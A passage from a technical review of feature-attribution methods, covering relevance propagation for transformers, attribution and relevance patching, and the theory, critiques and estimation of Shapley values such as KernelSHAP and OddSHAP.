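| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The zeros come from normalisation layers without a propagation rule, where gradient times input loses nearly all the relevance. Those maps still located the right object most of the time, so a test of location alone would not reveal the fault. HiLRP's sums are also far from 1. It conserves relevance exactly only between tokens, and its rule for the first layers, which read the pixels, loses between a fifth and seven eighths of the total.

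The team also compared the methods with Shapley values, which they estimated for segments of 50 images. HiLRP's rank correlation with them was 0.53 on two models and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Integrated gradients scored between 0.19 and 0.28. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's late feature maps by their gradients, came close to HiLRP on the first two models but fell to 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2. The team did not include AttnLRP in this comparison, so it is unclear how much HiLRP's better conservation contributes to the agreement.

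*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which works at a lower level still. It assigns rules to 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and applies them to the record of operations that software keeps for computing gradients. This record often lacks values that LRP needs. For example, both derivatives of a sum a + b are 1, so the software doesn't need to store a and b. DynamicLRP postpones such a step until it has recovered the missing values from further back in the network.

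DynamicLRP's rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and sound. This shows that the procedure can run on these models, but not that its scores are faithful. In a removal test on an image transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while integrated gradients scored 0.10. Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax for this test, so the tie is not evidence for AttnLRP's softmax rule. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second and used 1.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 6.0 images per second and 0.96 gigabytes for AttnLRP.

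### Scoring a model's internal components

Researchers use the same first-order estimate to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour. The direct method, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from a second prompt. The change in output is the component's effect. This takes a separate forward pass for every component.

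Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. For a component with activation n and an output measure L, the estimate is

(n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n,

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. This is a first-order Taylor term, and it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass in total. It inherits the weaknesses of the gradient, however, including noise and the failure at LayerNorm.

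In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient in this formula with the factor from LRP, which takes the same amount of computation. They tested this method, relevance patching (RelP), on sentences such as "After Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". In the second prompt, the names are swapped. The table shows how closely attribution patching (first) and RelP (second) correlate with activation patching in four of the eight models. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

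| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP came closer to activation patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The agreement was weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the results for small models may not hold for larger ones. RelP used no special rule for attention in these experiments. Its advantage came from its rules for LayerNorm, activation functions and gates, which fits the earlier finding that LayerNorm caused most of the problems with gradient times input.

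In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the signal passes through the values and how much through the weights. Their method also takes one forward and one backward pass, and it uses AttnLRP's softmax expansion. It scored input tokens best when 50 to 70% of the signal went through the values and their counterparts in the feed-forward layers, and internal components best when the share was about 20%. CP-LRP corresponds to sending everything through the values and AttnLRP to sending half, so the better choice may depend on whether one wants to explain the input or the model's internal components.

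## The Shapley value of a feature

The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to each coalition (subset) of the other features. It uses only the model's outputs, whereas relevance propagation follows a network's internal steps and can therefore give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a way to divide what the players of a game earn by cooperating. *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (Chen, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the average increase in profit when that employee joins the colleagues already there.

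### Averaging over orderings

A value function v gives a number v(S) for each coalition S. Suppose the d features arrive one at a time. When feature i arrives, the value changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S contains the features that came earlier. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all d! orderings π:

φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ_π [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with S the features that precede i in π.

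Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use a model that recognises study rooms:

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book.

Each feature is 1 if the object is in the scene and 0 if it is not. With all three objects present, the output is 5. Setting absent features to 0 gives these contributions:

| Order of arrival | Book adds | Desk adds | Lamp adds |
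|---|---|---|---|
| Book, desk, lamp | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Book, lamp, desk | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Desk, book, lamp | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Lamp, book, desk | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Desk, lamp, book | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp, desk, book | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Before rounding, the scores add up to 5.

Many orderings put the same features before i. The features in S can arrive in |S|! orders, and those after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders, so the average is also a weighted sum over coalitions:

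φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with S running over all coalitions without i.

For the book, the empty coalition and {desk, lamp} have weight 1/3 each, and {desk} and {lamp} have weight 1/6 each. The sum is 3/3 + 5/3 + 3/6 + 3/6 = 3.67, as before. The weights of all coalitions of a given size add up to 1/d. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so Shapley values usually have to be estimated for models with many features.

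### Splitting each interaction equally

The same scores follow from Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend a(S) is what remains of v(S) after subtracting the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside S, including the empty one:

a(S) = v(S) − Σ a(T), summed over all T inside S other than S itself.

In the example, the book alone has a dividend of 3. The book and desk together are also worth 3, so their joint dividend is 0. All three objects together are worth 5, which leaves a dividend of 2 for their interaction, the part of the output that appears only when all three are present. Deng and colleagues prove that such dividends correspond to groups of terms in a Taylor expansion around the baseline.

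The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

φᵢ = Σ a(S)/|S|, summed over all coalitions S that contain i.

In any ordering, the dividend of S is added when the last member of S arrives. Each member is equally likely to be last, so the members share the dividend equally. The book therefore gets 3 + 2/3, and the desk and lamp get 2/3 each. A dividend can also be negative. If two features each give an output of 1 alone and also give 1 together, each feature's own dividend is 1, the pair's dividend is −1, and each feature scores ½.

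### Why the axioms leave one solution

Shapley's axioms resemble four of the properties from the beginning of this report, but they apply to the game v and not to the model f. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) writes them out in this form:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- *Dummy*: a player who adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
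- *Symmetry*: two players score the same if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- *Linearity*: the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the scores for each game.

Only one method satisfies all four, and an example helps show why. Suppose a game is worth 1 to any coalition containing every member of some group T, and 0 to all others. Players outside T add nothing, so they score zero by the dummy axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so they score the same by symmetry. Their scores add up to 1 by efficiency, so each scores 1/|T|.

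Every game can be written in exactly one way as a constant plus a weighted sum of such simple games, where the weights are the Harsanyi dividends a(T). For instance, the study-room game is 3 times the simple game for {book} plus 2 times the simple game for all three objects. By linearity, player i's score must be the sum of a(T)/|T| over all groups T that contain i, which is the formula above.

The proof needs linearity because the other axioms also allow the total to be split equally among all players who are not dummies, which would give the book, desk and lamp 1.67 each. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) notes that game theorists have called additivity, a part of linearity, less innocent than the other axioms, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Sums have a clearer meaning for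 models. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, so one might expect its scores to be the average of the trees' scores.

### From game theory to SHAP

Statisticians were using the Shapley value by the 1980s to divide a regression model's goodness of fit among its variables. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) traces how people came to use it to explain single predictions. In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Šikonja retrained a model on every subset of the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later used a single trained model and averaged its output over possible values of the absent features, which they assumed to be independent and uniformly distributed.

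In 2017, Lundberg and Lee brought several attribution methods together under the name SHAP and released software for computing the scores. They defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating present and absent features as independent. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the Shapley value as the de facto standard for explaining complex models.

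Lundberg and Lee also claimed that the symmetry axiom was redundant given consistency, the condition that a feature cannot score less in a game where it contributes more. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a method that adds features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, this method assigns the whole output to the last feature. It violates symmetry but satisfies all the other conditions, so symmetry is necessary.

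### Three ways to treat absent features

A model needs a value for every feature, so it has no output for a coalition until someone decides what to do about the absent ones. The axioms don't settle this. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that earlier uniqueness proofs did not cover the choice of value function, and that different choices give very different scores. Three choices are common:

| Value function | v(S) | Values of the absent features |
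|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | f(x_S, x′_rest) | Those of the baseline |
| Interventional, or marginal | Average of f(x_S, X_rest) | Those of random examples from the data |
| Conditional | Average of f(X) given X_S = x_S | Those of examples that match the input on S |

Suppose a patient's weight is present and their body mass index (BMI) is absent. The conditional value function averages only over BMIs that are plausible for that weight. The interventional one averages over the BMIs of all patients, which can produce combinations of weight and BMI that no real person could have. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two are equal only when the features are independent. With either function, the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output.

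Scores are easiest to compute with a single baseline, but they can depend on arbitrary choices in how the data are coded. Chen considers a linear model whose prediction is 10 lower for men than for women. With a baseline of zeros, a man's gender scores 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1. An average baseline gives −5 under either coding when half the people are men, but it describes a person who is half male and half female. Averaging the scores over many baselines avoids such artificial inputs and gives exactly the interventional Shapley value.

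Sundararajan and Najmi see an advantage in being able to choose the baseline. If a bank rejects a loan application, it can explain the decision using a baseline that has the applicant's age and differs only in features the applicant could change. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can act on.

They also prove a uniqueness theorem for single-baseline Shapley values, stated in terms of the model itself. It requires completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetry, invariance to units, and demand monotonicity, along with some technical assumptions. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature cannot lower its score. If this condition is replaced with proportionality, from the water-bill example, the unique method is integrated gradients instead.

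For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, in proportion to the inputs. The Shapley values, which come from changing one feature at a time, are 170 and 46.

### A feature that the model never uses

The difference between interventional and conditional values is clearest when one feature copies another. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and suppose x₂ equals x₁ in all the data. Both features average 0, and the input is (1, 1).

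| Features present | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Scores of x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

With the interventional value function, setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ at its average of 0. With the conditional value function, knowing x₂ is 1 means x₁ must also be 1, so the expected output is 1. The feature added first then gets credit for the whole output, and averaging over the two orders gives the unused copy, x₂, half of it.

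Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of this example to show that conditional scores can be nonzero for a feature the model ignores. The scores still satisfy Shapley's dummy axiom, because x₂ is not a dummy in the conditional game, where its presence alone raises the value from 0 to 1.

Whether an unused feature should get credit depends on the purpose of the explanation. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, where a lender discriminates through a proxy such as the applicant's neighbourhood. Conditional scores can show that a model's output correlates with a protected characteristic even if the model never receives it as an input. But Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor will see a high score for a protected feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

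Chen reports on a real model that predicted mortality without using BMI. BMI still came out as important under conditional Shapley values because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. Chen recommends interventional values for studying how a model works as a function, for instance when debugging it, and conditional values for finding out what information its predictions depend on.

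### Estimating conditional values

Computing conditional values requires knowing how the features depend on one another. The most direct estimate averages the model's output over the training examples that match the input on S. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when the features are continuous. If no other example shares any of the input's exact values, only the input matches for any nonempty S. The first feature added then gets the entire difference from the average output, and because each feature comes first equally often, all features end up with equal scores.

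They tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features, using a linear model that used only three of them. The seven unused features received non-zero conditional scores, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Counting close matches as matches reduced the problem, but the scores then depended on how close a match had to be.

Chen agrees that exact matching works poorly and notes that researchers usually fit a separate model to estimate the conditional distributions. The equal scores are therefore a fault of the estimate, not the definition. However, errors in the second model affect the explanation of the first.

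Two other objections from Sundararajan and Najmi are weaker. In one example, the conditional scores for a sum of two models differ from the sum of the models' separate scores. But the example gives each separate model one feature and the combined model two, so the games have different players. If all three games include both features, the scores do add up, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages.

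The other objection is that two features can get different scores even when they play the same role in the function. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ is 2 in 20%, their scores at (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.8. Janzing and colleagues reply that this makes sense, since x₂ is further from its average and so moves the output further from the output's average. The symmetry property defined earlier also doesn't apply, because it requires the two features to have the same reference values.

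### The causal argument for interventional values

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional values by distinguishing a real-world feature from the number entered into the model. Changing the number entered for a patient's weight does not change the patient's BMI or blood pressure. The entered numbers cause the output, however the real-world features affect one another.

To measure the effect of the inputs in S, one should therefore set them to their actual values and leave the distribution of the other inputs unchanged. The resulting expected output, written with do(X_S = x_S) in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, equals the interventional value. Conditional values are instead the outputs expected after learning x_S. On this view, SHAP's approximation was right and its original definition was wrong, so replacing the approximation with better conditional estimates would make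 the scores worse.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third answer, which accounts for interventions in the real world. If x₁ causes its copy x₂, changing x₂ has no effect on x₁, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. If x₂ causes x₁, changing x₂ also changes x₁ and therefore the output, so each feature scores 0.5. A related method, asymmetric Shapley values, keeps the conditional value function but averages only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, this method gives all the credit to x₂. Asymmetric Shapley values do not satisfy the symmetry axiom, and both methods need causal knowledge that, as Chen notes, is missing in most applications.

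### Unrealistic inputs and redundant features

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between interventional and conditional values as a catch-22. Interventional values require the model's output for combinations of feature values that never occur. Suppose a dataset has a third feature that is the product of the first two, x₃ = x₁x₂. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 are present, x₃ should be 6, but the interventional average uses values of x₃ from other examples. Training does little to constrain the model's output on such inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this to hide discrimination.

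In the copied-feature example, x₂ always equals x₁ in real data, so the models x₁ and 2x₁ − x₂ give identical outputs on it. At (1, 1), the interventional scores are 1 and 0 for the first model but 2 and −1 for the second, while the conditional scores are 0.5 and 0.5 for both. Interventional scores thus reflect differences between models that have no effect on real predictions.

Conditional values avoid the unrealistic inputs, but they depend on which features are included. Let f = x₁x₂, where the features are independent with an average of 0, and let the input be (1, 1). Each feature scores 1/2. If we add an exact copy of x₂ as a third feature, x₁ scores 2/3, while x₂ and its copy score 1/6 each. The copy adds no information, but it lowers the combined share of x₂ and its copy from 1/2 to 1/3. Two audits of effectively the same model could therefore give a sensitive feature different scores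 if only one of them included a close substitute for it.

Chen replies that any measure of importance has to decide how to share credit among correlated features, so the existence of two kinds of Shapley values is not a special weakness of the method. Even in a linear model, the coefficients can be split between two nearly identical features in many ways without affecting accuracy. This is a fair answer to the complaint that there are two kinds, but each still has its drawbacks.

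Kumar and colleagues raise another objection, which applies even when the features are independent. If a model multiplies its features together and each has an average of 0, every feature gets the same score, f(x)/d. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 10), the output is 20 and each feature scores 6.67, despite their very different sizes. They conclude that Shapley values are informative for additive models but much less so for others.

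Deng and colleagues' standard suggests a partial defence of equal shares. They consider an attribution faithful if it credits each interaction entirely to the features that take part in it. Here the whole output is one interaction, and replacing any of the three features with its average of 0 would remove it, so an equal split meets the standard. Other splits would also meet it, so the standard alone cannot justify equal shares.

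People also can't tell from a high score how to improve their outcome. Kumar and colleagues give the one-feature model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The output averages 0 over the data and is 2 at x = 1, so x scores 2 there. The output is already at its maximum at that point, so raising x further would lower it, although someone might conclude the opposite from the score.

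### Zero scores for decisive features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, raise an objection that does not depend on correlation between features. They assume that features are independent and all inputs are equally likely, so interventional and conditional scores are the same. They then compare the scores with a logical notion of relevance, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose that guarantee.

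One of their examples is a classifier with three yes-or-no features. It returns x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. At the input (1, 0, 1), it returns 0. The values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantee this, and no other minimal set does, so x₃ is irrelevant. But the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8. The score for x₃ is positive because fixing x₃ = 1 raises the average output whenever x₁ is not fixed.

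The reverse can also happen. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, describe a small regression tree with two features and these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 is enough on its own to make the output 1, but x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1/4. Adding x₁ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel. The cancellation can also be seen by using single baselines, since x₁ scores 0.5 measured from (0, 0) and −0.5 measured from (0, 1).

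*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misleading rankings exist for functions with arbitrarily many yes-or-no features. The proof doesn't establish how often they occur in models that people use.

One possible reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which predates the dispute, treats Shapley values and minimal sets as equally valid kinds of explanation. Shapley values average over many alternative inputs, while minimal sets concern what is sufficient for the prediction at hand. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that people commonly take a score of zero to mean that a feature had no influence, and that the examples disprove this interpretation. This is a convincing warning about how to read the scores, but it doesn't show that they fail to measure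 the average change that defines them.

The critics have also changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed and suggests that some coalitions should not count. A year later, Létoffé and colleagues blamed only the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same view and keeps the Shapley value with a different value function. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still cites the use of Shapley values in explainability as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

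The replacement value function is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the regression tree, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For some types of classifier, however, the new scores are much harder to compute than the usual ones.

They also tested a change that needs less computation, which is to run the SHAP software on a model that outputs only whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees from their earlier work, the ordinary software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. These trees came from examples of misleading scores, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary models. The modified version isn't guaranteed to avoid misleading scores,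 because they can also occur with yes-or-no outputs.

Both modifications discard the size and direction of changes in the output. With the stricter value function, no score is negative and the scores always add up to 1, whether the model predicts a price of $100 or $1 million. The scores rank features by their role in guaranteeing the prediction, but they no longer divide the output among the features.

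## Computing Shapley values

Computing the exact sum requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ coalitions of d features, about a million outputs for 20 features and a billion for 30. An interventional value function averages over data examples, so each coalition takes one model evaluation per example. With 50 examples, 20 features take about 50 million evaluations. Software therefore either uses the model's structure or estimates the scores from a sample of coalitions.

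### Which models allow an exact answer

Exact computation can be fast even with many coalitions, since a formula may avoid listing them, as it does for linear models. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, worked out where such shortcuts exist. In the table, "polynomial" means some algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means such an algorithm would also yield one for famous problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

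| Model | Single baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add up their trees' outputs | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features, otherwise hard |
| Tree ensembles that classify by vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The interventional result in the first row covers independent features, a finite dataset, and hidden Markov models, which generate the features one after another from a hidden state. Conditional values are already hard to compute for a single decision tree when the features follow the distribution of an ordinary dataset.

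Computing Shapley values is NP-hard for tree ensembles that predict by majority vote, because such an ensemble can encode a logical formula. Suppose the formula has m clauses that must all hold. The ensemble has one tree per clause, which votes yes if the clause holds and an extra feature is on, and m − 1 trees that always vote no. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees then votes yes only if every clause holds and the extra feature is on. With all zeros as the baseline and all ones as the input, the extra feature has a positive Shapley value exactly when some combination of the other features satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete.

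Marzouk and colleagues use weighted voting to show that Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks. Suppose three voters have 3, 3 and 1 votes and a motion needs 6. The third voter is a dummy, because that vote never changes the outcome. With many voters, it is hard to tell whether a given voter is a dummy. A sigmoid network can simulate the vote, and a voter's Shapley value then exceeds a known threshold only if the voter is not a dummy. The argument works with a single baseline, so the problem remains hard even for the simplest value function.

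Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, looked for the part of a network that causes the trouble. They studied interventional values for binarized networks, in which all weights and activations are −1 or +1. The problem is hard even with one hidden layer, so limiting the depth doesn't help. Limiting the width, the number of neurons per layer, does. Their method rewrites the network as a tensor train, a chain of small arrays that one multiplies in sequence, in time

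Rᵂ × (a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs).

Here W is the width, and R, a measure of sparsity, is the number of matching inputs a neuron needs to switch on. The time is polynomial for a fixed width, and the first factor is constant if R is also fixed. With R = 10, that factor is 100,000 for a width of 5 and 10⁵⁰ for a width of 50, so the computation is still infeasible for networks of ordinary width.

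Shapley values can be hard to compute even for models that people consider easy to interpret. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) examines models that apply a separate function to each feature and add up the results. If the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its function's value minus that function's average, which is easy to compute when the feature has only a few possible values. The average is hard to compute when the features range widely and the functions are neural networks or boosted trees. If the model turns the sum into a yes or no, the features interact through the threshold, and computing Shapley values is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

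All of these are worst-case results, so they rule out an exact algorithm that is fast for every network, but they don't rule out good estimates for a particular network.

### Sampling orderings

The simplest estimator averages each feature's contributions over a random sample of orderings instead of all d! of them. An ordering takes d + 1 evaluations, and the first and last are the same for all orderings.

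In the study-room example, adding the book first, then the desk, then the lamp gives contributions of 3, 0 and 2, and the reverse order gives the book all 5. Averaging these two orderings gives estimates of 4 for the book, 0 for the desk and 1 for the lamp, compared with exact values of 3.67, 0.67 and 0.67. The estimates add up to 5 because the changes along any ordering add up to the whole rise in output. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero, but the typical error only halves when the number of orderings quadruples.

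Chen describes a variant, IME, that samples each feature separately. It needs about twice as many evaluations per contribution because neighbouring features no longer share evaluations, and the scores may not add up exactly to the required total. But IME can use more samples for features whose contributions vary a lot. Dividing the gap equally among the scores corrects the total. For example, if three scores add up to 4.7 instead of 5, each rises by 0.1. This correction never increases the Euclidean distance between the scores and the exact values.

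Another sampler draws a probability q uniformly between 0 and 1, switches on each of the other features with probability q, and measures the effect of adding feature i. The average effect over q is again the Shapley value. For the book, the average effect at a given q is 3 + 2q², because the desk and lamp are both present with probability q². Averaging this over q from 0 to 1 gives the book's Shapley value, 3 + 2/3.

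### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 work, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for scores φᵢ such that adding up the scores of the features in S predicts v(S) as well as possible. Writing D for the set of all features, it minimises

Σ_S w(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i in S} φᵢ]²

over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, with the condition that the scores add up to v(D) − v(∅). The weight of a coalition with s members is

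w(S) = 1 / [s(d − s) · (d choose s)].

Very small and very large coalitions have the largest weights. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has weight 1/90, and a coalition of five has weight 1/6,300.

These particular weights make the best fit equal to the Shapley values, which Charnes and co-workers proved in 1988. To see why, set the derivatives of the objective to zero and subtract the condition for feature j from the condition for feature i. After some algebra, this leaves

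φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})],

where T runs over the coalitions that contain neither feature. Subtracting the Shapley formulas for i and j gives the same expression. The scores therefore have the right differences and the right total, and only one set of numbers has both. For the book and the desk, T is either empty or contains the lamp. Both cases have a weight of ½ and a difference of 3, so the book must score 3 more than the desk, as it does.

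The full regression still needs all 2ᵈ coalitions. KernelSHAP samples them according to the weights and solves the smaller regression. The result is consistent, meaning it becomes exact once the sample covers every coalition.

### Paired sampling and the odd part of the value function

A simple change makes KernelSHAP much more accurate. Whenever the sample includes a coalition S, it also includes its complement, the set of all features outside S. People used this paired sampling for years without a general explanation of why it works. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* supplies one by splitting the value function into two parts:

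v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)]/2 and v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)]/2,

where Sᶜ is the complement. The odd part changes sign when one swaps a coalition for its complement, and the even part stays the same. The paper proves that the Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

The even part has Shapley values of zero because the changes a feature causes in each ordering and its reverse cancel. Suppose feature i arrives after the coalition S in one ordering. In the reverse ordering, it arrives after all the features that came later the first time. For an even function, a coalition and its complement have equal values, so the change that i causes in the reverse ordering is the negative of the change in the original.

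In the study-room example, the book alone is worth 3 and its complement, the desk and lamp, is worth 0. The odd and even parts are both 1.5. The scores do not depend on the even part.

With paired samples, the regression splits into separate fits for the odd and even parts, so the even part doesn't affect the scores. Mayer and Wüthrich had already proved in 2025 that paired KernelSHAP gives exact values when no interaction involves more than two features. The new theorem explains their result, because two-feature interactions add only to the even part once the single-feature effects are separated out.

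With pairing, m evaluations yield only m/2 independent observations, so it is not guaranteed to help, although it did on every dataset in the paper's comparison. Chen tested pairing too, using boosted-tree models. Paired KernelSHAP approached the exact values fastest with 10 and 79 features, but with 280 features, the samplers that treat each feature separately were faster. Chen suspected that this was because they waste little computation on features with no effect. When Chen added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset, the performance of those samplers indeed worsened least.

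### Better regressions

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduces LeverageSHAP, which keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples coalitions by their leverage scores. A leverage score measures how strongly one data point can influence a regression. LeverageSHAP chooses each coalition size equally often, then picks a random coalition of that size. KernelSHAP favours very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, it draws coalitions of one feature almost three times as often as coalitions of five.

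*PolySHAP* (2026) makes the fitted function more flexible by adding terms for chosen groups of features to the one term per feature. Each group's term counts only when the whole group is present. After the fit, PolySHAP divides each group's coefficient equally among its members, just as the Shapley value divides Harsanyi dividends. This doesn't change the exact scores, because fitting the polynomial first and then fitting the additive function to it gives the same result as fitting the additive function directly. The drawback is that the time for the regression grows with the square of the number of terms, and 100 features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

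RegressionMSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits boosted trees to the sampled coalition values instead. A fast algorithm for trees, described below, computes the exact Shapley values of this stand-in, v̂. These would stay slightly wrong even with unlimited samples if trees of that size cannot reproduce v. By linearity, however,

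φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(v̂) + φᵢ(v − v̂).

RegressionMSR estimates the last term from the trees' errors on the sampled coalitions. It uses maximum sample reuse (MSR), which compares a weighted average over coalitions with feature i to one over coalitions without it, so every evaluation contributes to every feature's score. If the trees fit well, the errors are small and the correction has little noise.

OddSHAP, the method that *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* introduces, combines these ideas. It describes the value function by Fourier terms, which equal +1 when an even number of a group's features is present and −1 when the number is odd. Terms for groups of one, three or five features are odd functions, and terms for groups of two or four are even. The algorithm has three steps:

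1. Evaluate m coalitions in complementary pairs.
2. Fit boosted trees to the results and find the largest Fourier terms with an odd number of features.
3. Run KernelSHAP's weighted regression with the single-feature terms and those larger terms, and compute the scores from the coefficients β:

φᵢ = −2 Σ β_T/|T|, summed over the odd-sized groups T that contain i.

The book's own term has a coefficient of −1.75 and the term for all three objects has a coefficient of −0.25, so the book's Shapley value is −2(−1.75 − 0.25/3) = 3.67. The terms for pairs don't contribute. By default, OddSHAP uses one regression term for every ten evaluations. If m is below 10d, it returns the Shapley values of the trees.

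### How accurate the estimators are

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* compared eleven methods on 30 predictions from each of eight models, which have 14 to 101 features. The table shows the results with roughly 100 evaluations per feature. Rank 1 is best. The errors are for a 79-feature model trained on the health survey NHANES, using 5,864 evaluations.

| Method | Average rank | Mean squared error on NHANES (× 10⁻⁵) |
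|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 5.8 |
| RegressionMSR | 2.62 | 24 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.25 | 62 |
| PolySHAP, groups of up to three | 3.25 (four models) | – |
| Boosted trees without correction | 5.00 | 70 |
| Sampling orderings | 5.62 | 350 |
| MSR alone | 7.75 | 4,700 |

The errors in the table are squared, which exaggerates the differences between methods. Sampling orderings has 60 times the squared error of OddSHAP, but its scores are typically only about eight times as far off.

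Six of the eight models were boosted trees, because exact Shapley values can't otherwise be computed for so many features. This may favour methods that fit trees. The other two were neural networks with 14 and 16 features, few enough to calculate the values exactly, and RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP on both. It therefore isn't clear which method is best for neural networks with many features.

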